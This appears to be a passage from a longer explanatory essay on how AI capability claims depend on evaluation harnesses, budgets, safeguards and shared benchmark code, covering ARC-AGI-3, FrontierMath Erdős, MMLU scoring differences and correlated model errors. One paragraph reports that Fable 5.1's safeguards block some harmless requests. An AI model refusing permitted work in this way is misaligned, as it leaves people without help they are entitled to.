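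A complete switch to Huawei's Ascend chips would affect evaluators as well as developers. CAISI could compare V4 Pro with GPT-5 under controlled conditions because it could download the model and run it on Nvidia chips. If DeepSeek made a later model that ran only on Ascend chips, CAISI would have to obtain Huawei hardware or rewrite the software for Nvidia chips, and a poor rewrite could make the model look further behind than it was.

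## What GPT-6 Astra can do for different users

A poor software rewrite could make a DeepSeek model look weaker than it is, and an unsuitable harness can do the same to an American model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The model's weights were the same in both.

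ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model loses marks for unnecessary actions even if it finishes the level.

With the Standard harness, the model writes its own notes on what to remember. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the record of a game grows too long, the adapter uses *compaction*, replacing the record with a summary so the model can continue.

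OpenAI had argued for both features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness dropped the oldest moves from long games. It also discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

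Astra's results show an even larger effect.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the choice of harness still changes the score by 36 points. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

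ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because every model gets the same simple interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, use these features, so results with the adapter are closer to what its customers get.

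Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it did this too. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large increase. But a company that has already chosen Astra and is deciding what software to run it in should care more about the difference between Astra's own scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

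ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, that let Astra run code. Astra wrote programs for each game, including one that found routes through a maze and another that predicted where guards would walk. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers didn't have such tools.

### Two Erdős problems or five

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark fixes both the harness and the budget, much as CAISI fixed the number of tokens in its comparison of Chinese and American models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All were open in August 2026, and Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each attempt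 is limited to $300 and 72 hours, with no human guidance. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Even this score depends on the exact spending limit. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra could therefore spend more than Epoch intended, and it disproved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three solutions instead of two.

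Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, so about 98% of the money went on attempts that found nothing. Someone who knew in advance which five problems Astra could solve might have needed less than $2,000. In practice, a large budget mostly pays for trying many problems without knowing which ones Astra can solve. Epoch also changed the harness, which may account for some of the increase from two solved problems to five.

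Repeated attempts are useful here because Lean identifies the successful ones automatically. If each attempt at problem 548 has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts have about a 70% chance of producing at least one proof, though three attempts are too few to establish the true chance. A company that uses Astra for legal advice can't retry as easily, because a lawyer would have to read every answer to find a good one.

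The cost of failures also matters for developers' claims about their own models. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that Astra had produced before its release. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Judging by Epoch's attempts, the full cost, including failures, could have been a hundred times as high.

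A skilled user may matter as much as a large budget. Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68 problems, but in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, another well-known open problem, and said he had found it using the same model. This suggests that a model's score without guidance can understate what an expert can do with it, though the comparison isn't controlled, because the problems were different and nobody knows how many mathematicians tried something similar and failed.

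### Safeguards and access

Customers can choose a harness and decide how much to spend, but the developer decides which requests to allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with "identical model weights" and different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, and its safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. In September, Anthropic was relaxing the life sciences safeguards for approved users and planned to do the same for cybersecurity. A user's country could matter too, since tbreak reported that Mythos 5.1 was at first limited to a set of US organisations.

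Every customer with an Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. This lets customers without direct access to the model use some of its cyber abilities for defence, but only for that task.

A safeguard may also replace a strong model with a weaker one instead of refusing the request. When Fable 5 came out in June, it passed certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Customers who paid for Fable 5 therefore got roughly the capability of Opus 4.8 on those questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards still block some harmless requests, because the company wanted a wide margin of safety.

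OpenAI similarly lets a small group of selected testers make advanced cyber requests that the public version of Astra refuses. According to Willison, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two cyber benchmarks. These scores are a poor guide to what the public can do with Astra if it refuses their requests.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 should perform equally well when no safeguard is involved, such as when proving a theorem. One score can therefore describe what both groups of Anthropic's customers can do in pure mathematics, but not in cybersecurity.

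### A model that only OpenAI could use

Some models have no outside users. On 8 September, days after Astra's release, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations describing the flow stop giving finite values. OpenAI described the internal model that produced the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI's system had coordinated as many as 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, which amounts to up to 880,000 hours of agents' work, or about a century.

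In October, OpenAI published over 700 more proofs from the same unreleased model, including solutions to many of the problems on Bloom's list. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Astra had solved only five of them in the attempts that Epoch reported in September.

Outsiders could check OpenAI's Lean proofs without access to the model, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how much it cost. So they could confirm that OpenAI, with its model, staff and computers, had solved some very hard problems. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean version could contain errors, so mathematicians had to check those themselves.

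But a proof doesn't show how often the model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also notes that outsiders often can't tell what a result cost, how much mathematicians guided the model or how far it relied on existing work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) found that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. Bloom's list helps a little, because he chose the problems before OpenAI published its proofs. But outsiders can't work out a success rate from the number of solutions unless they also know how many of the 68 problems OpenAI tried, and how often.

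The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over how much OpenAI's model had done independently. According to Scientific American, the proof's method resembled one that two outside mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had used. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's. The proof checker Lean can't settle the dispute because it only verifies that a proof is correct.

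The October proofs also don't show how much better the unreleased model was than Astra. Epoch's 3% score for Astra came from one attempt per problem at $300. Comparing the two models would require running the new one under the same limits, which outsiders couldn't do without access. They could only conclude that OpenAI could do more mathematics with its unreleased model than Astra's score suggested.

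### Harding and Sharadin's definition

To tell which of Astra's scores shows its capability, we need to know what a capability is. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators assume a definition when they treat a score as evidence of capability, often without stating it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give an explicit definition. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

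"Trying" means that the best explanation of the model's output is that it was an attempt at the task. It doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't adding, because it would also answer 57 if the first number were 24. A model that is adding changes its answer when the numbers change, but not when only the wording changes.

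The full definition requires at least one set of *background conditions*, such as a particular prompt and harness, under which the model's attempts reliably succeed across many examples of the task. A model can fail under other conditions and still have the capability, just as an expert who misjudges a vase in a badly lit room may still be able to recognise forgeries.

On this account, Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that it can solve ARC-AGI-3 games, and its 62.7% shows how much worse it performs under less suitable conditions. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each best, as long as each model is really attempting the task. That favours OpenAI's approach over a single shared harness.

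However, they also think very complex software around a model can turn it into a new model. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves probably doesn't do so, but coordinating 10,000 agents might. Someone would have to decide whether each company's harness creates a new model. ARC Prize avoids these decisions by giving every model the same harness, although it may suit some models better than others.

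Harding and Sharadin's account handles safeguards well. They imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the filter masks it, so the model and filter together lack the ability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are close to a real example. They share the same weights and therefore the same general cybersecurity abilities, but a Fable 5.1 customer can't use those abilities where the safeguards work.

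The definition is less helpful for judging cost, because it requires only that suitable conditions exist, however expensive they are. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model that chooses every word at random, to show that one lucky success isn't enough for a capability. But with a Lean checker and unlimited attempts, a system built around even that model would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one, so it would be perfectly reliable but of no practical use.

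A fixed budget rules this out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model is likely enough to solve it within a given computation budget. If "likely enough" means at least a 50% chance, problem 74 is almost certainly within Astra's capability, because Astra solved it in all six attempts for at most $271 each. Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts, which is too little evidence to tell.

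### From models to actors

Harding and Sharadin define the capabilities of models and leave those of users to another paper. They note that a person may be able to do something with a model that the model can't do alone, as Alpöge may have done with Fable 5. A safeguard can also stop a customer from using an ability that the model has.

Their definition can still be extended from models to actors by saying that an actor can do a task if its attempts would reliably succeed with the models, permissions, software, money and staff it has. Under this definition, OpenAI's unreleased model adds to OpenAI's capability, but not to a customer's until the customer can use the model or its results.

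A claim about an actor's capability therefore has to specify:

- the model and version, and the safeguards that apply to this actor;
- the harness and tools;
- the budget, including money, time and the number of attempts;
- the people who guide the model and the method for checking its answers;
- the tasks, the success rate and the date.

"Astra can solve open Erdős problems" specifies little more than the model and the kind of task. A fuller claim is that by September 2026, Epoch AI could use a pre-release version of Astra to solve 2 of Bloom's 68 problems in its own harness, with Lean checking the proofs, no human guidance, and one attempt per problem of up to $300 and 72 hours. A university with the same model, harness and budget could expect a similar result on those problems. Epoch's score would be a much weaker guide to what the university could do if it also had a specialist to guide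 the search, or enough money for a hundred attempts at one problem.

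## How common tests and shared code make results comparable

Epoch AI could compare GPT-6 Astra, which solved two Erdős problems, with GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved none, because both models had the same conjectures, spending limit and proof checker. Speech researchers in the early 1980s often could not make such comparisons, because many laboratories tested their programs on private recordings and described the tests poorly. A program that got 95% of the words right in one laboratory might have been worse than one that got 80% right in another with a noisier room or speakers with stronger accents.

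### Speech recognition and the common task method

DARPA, the US military's research agency, changed this for practical reasons. Funders had been wary of speech recognition since 1969, when John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes a competition that Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed in 1985. Researchers would write programs to transcribe recordings they had never heard, and whoever got the most words right would win the grant. All the competitors had to share their methods.

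Charles Wayne, another programme manager, organised the first contest in 1987, between two programs. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, recognised speech using rules its team had written. The other, from BBN Technologies, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sequences of sounds and words are likely. Linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering", but BBN's program won narrowly. A year later, five more teams took part and the statistical approach won easily, which settled a question left open by years of argument, even though the scoring was crude.

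*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of the modern benchmarks that grew out of this method: a problem that specifies what to predict, a standard dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. The common training data stop a group from winning just because it collected more recordings. Hiding the test examples stops a program from winning by memorising the answers. Without an agreed scoring rule, one group might count an extra word as an error while another ignored it. The leaderboard lets a newcomer compare its program with one that another group tested years earlier. DARPA's requirement to share methods let the losers start the next round from the winner's ideas.

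Common tests made results comparable, but they defined success narrowly. Dropping "not" from "do not operate" counts as one missing word, just as dropping "the" from another sentence does, although only the first error reverses an instruction. The linguist Mark Liberman, who gave Koch and Peterson a history of the field, recalled a colleague's complaint that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again."

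### ImageNet and public test sets

Researchers in other fields soon adopted benchmarks. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how David Aha, a graduate student, created a repository at the University of California, Irvine, that made several datasets widely available. Many of the test sets became public, against the advice of statisticians, who wanted to restrict access to them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they shouldn't have.

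A researcher who tests 100 useless changes and keeps the highest-scoring one can mistake luck for progress. For example, if 100 programs guess the answers to the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions, they should all score about 50%, but the luckiest will probably score more than 51%.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that, in earlier studies, small changes in test data could alter a model's score considerably but usually left the order of models much the same. The order of models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also carried over to other image-recognition tests. An image model's rank on one common test was therefore fairly good evidence of its rank on another, even when its exact score was not good evidence of its score there.

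ImageNet is also the best-known example of a benchmark changing researchers' minds. In 2012, a deep neural network called AlexNet far outperformed its competitors in the annual ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says deep learning carried a stigma until it produced striking results on a benchmark that the community understood. Because rival methods had attempted the same task, sceptics could compare the results without trusting AlexNet's designers or accepting their theory.

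However, a competition can compare only the methods that people enter. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) points to later work showing that other designs, easier to explain and cheaper to run, could have produced the same jump in accuracy. Donoho argues that if someone had entered one of them in 2012, it might have attracted the investment that went to deep learning. The result showed that AlexNet was the best entry that year, but the investment that followed helped make its descendants better than the alternatives.

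### Frameworks, preprints and repositories

A common test lets groups compare finished programs, but it doesn't show why one program did better. Donoho attributes the recent pace of machine learning to three practices that became easy at about the same time: sharing data, sharing code that others can run, and competing on common challenges. He says progress is notably slower in fields that have adopted only one or two of them.

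Suppose a group in Zurich reads that a group in Beijing has improved an image classifier by three percentage points. The paper is on arXiv, a free website for preprints, so the Zurich group can read it before a journal has reviewed it. The Beijing group has put its code on GitHub, which records every change, so both groups can refer to the same version. The code uses PyTorch, a software framework that supplies standard parts for neural networks and the calculations for training them. The Zurich group therefore doesn't have to rewrite the classifier from a description and risk introducing mistakes. It can also download the trained model from Hugging Face and check the reported score without paying to train the model again.

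The Zurich group can now find out what caused the improvement. It might train its own classifier on Beijing's data and find that two of the three points came from the data rather than the new design. Without the shared code and data, the groups would know only that one system scored higher. Donoho says a scientist in such a field can start repeating another institution's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

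He thinks these practices explain recent progress better than any mysterious power inside the big laboratories does. Koch and Peterson put more weight on computing power and large datasets, which deep learning was unusually well suited to use. Both can matter, but sharing helps less when the experiment is expensive. For example, a university may be able to download the code for training a large model but not afford the training run.

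### One model with three scores on the same test

For their results to be comparable, groups need to share the code that asks and marks the questions as well as the questions themselves. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated why Meta's model LLaMA-65B had scored much lower on that leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face ran three versions of the evaluation code on the same models.

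| Model | Original code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by about seven points with either of the first two versions but trails it by four with EleutherAI's. LLaMA-65B's lead over GPT-NeoX-20B shrinks from 37 points with the original code to 16 with EleutherAI's.

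The prompts differed slightly, and the code also differed in what it counted as the model's answer. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most likely letter as the answer. HELM took the most likely of all tokens. If the most likely token was "Zygote" and C was the most likely of the four letters, the original code recorded C as the answer, while HELM marked the model wrong.

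EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including their text, so wording and length affected the result. Suppose the correct answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a wrong answer has two, each with a probability of 0.3. The correct answer has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.3², or 0.09, so the harness would select the wrong one. Adjusting for length would reverse the result, because each token in the correct answer is more probable.

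None of these rules is obviously right. The original rule helps a model that can pick the right answer but doesn't follow the format, whereas HELM's rule scores something closer to what a user would see. Anyone who reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it with EleutherAI's code would have got 48.8%, compared that with Meta's figure and concluded that training had gone wrong.

EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. Common evaluation software has made such discrepancies easier to prevent and find. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company started its leaderboard because developers published scores without code that others could run, often with prompts chosen to suit their own models. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in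 the same order. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) went further and published every prompt and every model's answers, so that outsiders could trace a surprising score to particular questions.

These improvements apply only where people use the same software. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of software flaws and identify attackers. It measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of models that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means the tests agree on only half the pairs. For the same ten models, tau was 0.29 on rating flaws and 0.24 on identifying attackers, so the benchmarks agreed on a little over 60% of pairs. They used different rules for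 extracting answers from a model's text and for handling aliases, such as whether to accept "Cozy Bear" for the hacking group also known as APT29. Yet a single component explained 95.25% of the variance across all the tasks in the study, so even a component that large is compatible with considerable disagreement about which of two models is better at a particular task.

The method used to combine results can also change which system ranks higher. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that test whether AI agents can make software run faster. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent reaches a reference level, while SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, an average that very low values pull down sharply. The official rankings of eight submissions disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs. Applying SWE-fficiency's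 rule to the GSO results produced a ranking that disagreed with SWE-fficiency's own on 11 pairs.

In an invented example, agent A matches an expert's speed-up on three tasks and achieves a tenth of it on a fourth, while agent B achieves 60% of it on all four. Counting the tasks on which each agent matches the expert puts A ahead, three to none, but the harmonic mean puts B ahead, 0.6 to about 0.31. A company that wants to match the expert as often as possible would choose A, and one that fears a very poor result would choose B.

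### Giving every model the same preparation

Even with identical code, some models are better prepared for a test than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem superior to another only because its developers trained it on more material resembling the test. This can happen without leaked answers, just as a student who has practised multiple-choice biology papers has an advantage over an equally able student who has only read the textbook.

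Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by training every model for every test. They chose 61 open models from six families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering subjects such as language, common sense, maths and medicine. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they *fine-tuned* it, which means they continued its training on a small set of relevant examples. These were the same for every model and separate from the test questions. They tried three learning speeds and kept the version that did best on a further set of examples. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pair of model and benchmark.

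| Measure | Models as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau between NQ-Open and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tau between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

With equal preparation, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders fell by about half, from roughly 24% to 12%. The ranking on NQ-Open, which asks general-knowledge questions without giving options, became much like the rankings on the other benchmarks, although NQ-Open had looked like a test of something different.

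The researchers describe the resulting table of scores as "essentially rank one". In a rank-one table, each entry is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. For example, if three models have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 and two benchmarks have multipliers of 10 and 5, the models score 10, 20 and 30 on the first benchmark and 5, 10 and 15 on the second. Approximating real scores also requires an average for each benchmark, and the first component still left 14% of the variance unexplained. Still, one number per model described the fine-tuned scores much better than the original ones.

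Suppose model A has an underlying strength of 60 and model B has 70, and familiarity with a test can add up to 20 points. A's developer trained it on many maths exercises, which add 15 points in maths and nothing elsewhere. B's developer trained it on general-knowledge quizzes, which add 5 points in general knowledge. A would then score 75 in maths and 60 in general knowledge, while B would score 70 and 75.

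| Model | Maths, as released | Knowledge, as released | Maths, after fine-tuning | Knowledge, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 90 | 90 |

As released, A is better at maths and B at general knowledge, so neither ranks clearly above the other. If fine-tuning gives both models the full 20-point benefit of preparation on each test, B leads by ten points on both, because the models then differ only in strength.

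Zhang and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had created the agreement. They ranked the models by how well each predicted new text from Wikipedia and other websites before this fine-tuning. For base models, which have been trained only to predict text, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the later rankings seem to reflect something the models already had. The average tau was only 0.51 for models that their developers had also trained to follow instructions.

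The resulting number measures a model's potential, not the performance a customer gets. Each model was fine-tuned into 24 specialists, and nobody tested whether one version could do well on all the benchmarks. Someone who downloads model A for maths and uses it as released still gets the better maths model. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models as released to decide which to use now, and after fine-tuning to decide which to adapt.

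The sample also favours a single ranking because its models are so varied. The largest had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the first component rose with the computing power used in training. The models were the same before and after, so their variety can't explain the increase from 70% to 86%, but the figure might be lower for ten models of similar ability. The study also doesn't show that the same would happen on long tasks with tools, since most of its tests were multiple-choice.

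The results are relevant to Burnham's question of whether models have one deep ability or many abilities that developers improve together. A model that learned maths well from a few thousand examples usually learned medicine and common sense well too, which favours the deep explanation. But the study gave each fine-tuned copy only the test it had been trained for, so the results don't show whether training in one domain improves the others.

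### Whether sharing makes models alike

Common tests influence what people build. In the 1990s and 2000s, machine-learning researchers used several families of methods with different strengths, including decision trees, which people can read, and Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty explicitly. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which could show that one method was best with 1,000 examples and another with a million. Koch and Peterson report that tables showing only accuracy have largely replaced these curves, so most comparisons no longer show how accuracy changes with the amount of training data.

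They call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows only one very productive crop. Several of the older methods faded quickly from about 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their explanation that when publication depends on record accuracy, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". A single score probably describes the surviving systems better than it would have described the earlier, more varied ones, partly because the systems that did badly on it are gone.

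Models built with the same methods and data may also fail in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. They ignored correct answers because two accurate models will agree on those even if they have nothing else in common.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
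|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, as one would expect if shared components cause shared mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. In their statistical model of the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

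Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than the models. Question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and people would often choose the same ones, so random choice is a low standard. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake. Such questions would account for a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate models. Kim and colleagues did find the same pattern in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés suited 30 jobs, but the human ratings they used as a standard are subjective.

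When one model marks another's work, errors they share can distort the score. Suppose two models get the same 20 of 100 questions wrong and choose the same wrong answer on 12 of them. If one marks the other without an answer key, it will accept those 12 wrong answers and give a score of 92% instead of 80%. In the real data, model judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, since a judge rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Using a judge from a different company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

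Similar models also provide less variety across an economy than the number of brands suggests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but anyone rejected because of a mistake the models share would have few other places to apply.

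### Whether models come to represent the world alike

Models might make similar mistakes because they organise information similarly. A neural network turns each word or picture into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*, and things the network treats as similar have similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. They found that vision models and language models increasingly agree about which things are similar as the models get larger.

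Researchers can use captioned photographs to measure how similarly a vision model and a language model represent the same scenes. For each photograph, they find the ten others whose representations are closest in the vision model. They then do the same for its caption in the language model and count the matches between the two lists. With 1,000 photographs, two unrelated models would have about 0.1 matches per photograph on average. A much larger overlap means the models have grouped the scenes in a similar way.

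If the hypothesis is right, it would help explain why one number works as well as it does. The same tasks should tend to be easy or hard for models that represent the world in similar ways, so those models would differ mainly in overall ability. But the models could also be alike because their developers read the same papers and train on much of the same internet text. Comparing models from one research community can't easily separate this influence from that of the world itself.

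Gröger and colleagues questioned how much convergence there is to explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which showed that larger networks can seem more alike by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the larger pair is more likely to produce a close match by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded and measured how much similarity remained.

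After this correction, the increase with size largely disappeared for measures that compare whole sets of representations but remained for measures that compare nearest neighbours. Larger models agreed more about which items are close together, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not be simply between local and global similarity.

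The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying it to the best match among many layers can remove a trend, and they conclude that global convergence is still an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations rather than a shared reality. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while acknowledging that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards.

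The finding that models increasingly agree on which items are nearest neighbours has survived the most tests. This similarity is limited, because two models could group photographs in the same way while only one of them could book a flight in a web browser. Claude and GPT models differ at programming and maths, which shows that developers can still produce models with distinct profiles using similar methods.

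### What laboratories no longer share

Many of these comparisons depend on access that companies can refuse. The original MMLU code needs the model's probabilities for each answer letter, which developers of closed models don't always reveal. Zhang and colleagues couldn't apply their method to commercial models whose providers don't allow suitable fine-tuning. They also note that many benchmarks no longer come with training examples. Kim and colleagues knew the architecture and size of the open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but not consistently those of the proprietary models elsewhere.

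Laboratories have also published less about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training data, and the company later did not disclose o1's training method. Outsiders can still give a closed model the same questions as its rivals and rank the results, but they can't find out whether it won because of a better design, more computing power or more practice at similar questions. The group in Zurich could find this out about Beijing's classifier.

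Companies also choose which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) studied the benchmarks that model developers highlight and found that many are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and maths. It argues that these benchmarks serve more as flexible marketing material than as standard measurements. When two developers highlight different tests, readers can't compare the results directly, just as the speech researchers couldn't when they used private recordings. Someone outside the companies has to run both models on the same tests.

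The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the chip maker Nvidia had confirmed its purchase of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, and promised to keep it open. Much evaluation code downloads models from Hugging Face by name, so if a future owner restricted access, researchers would have to find other copies and check that they were identical before repeating an old comparison.

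## Isolated research in cryptography and in the Soviet Union

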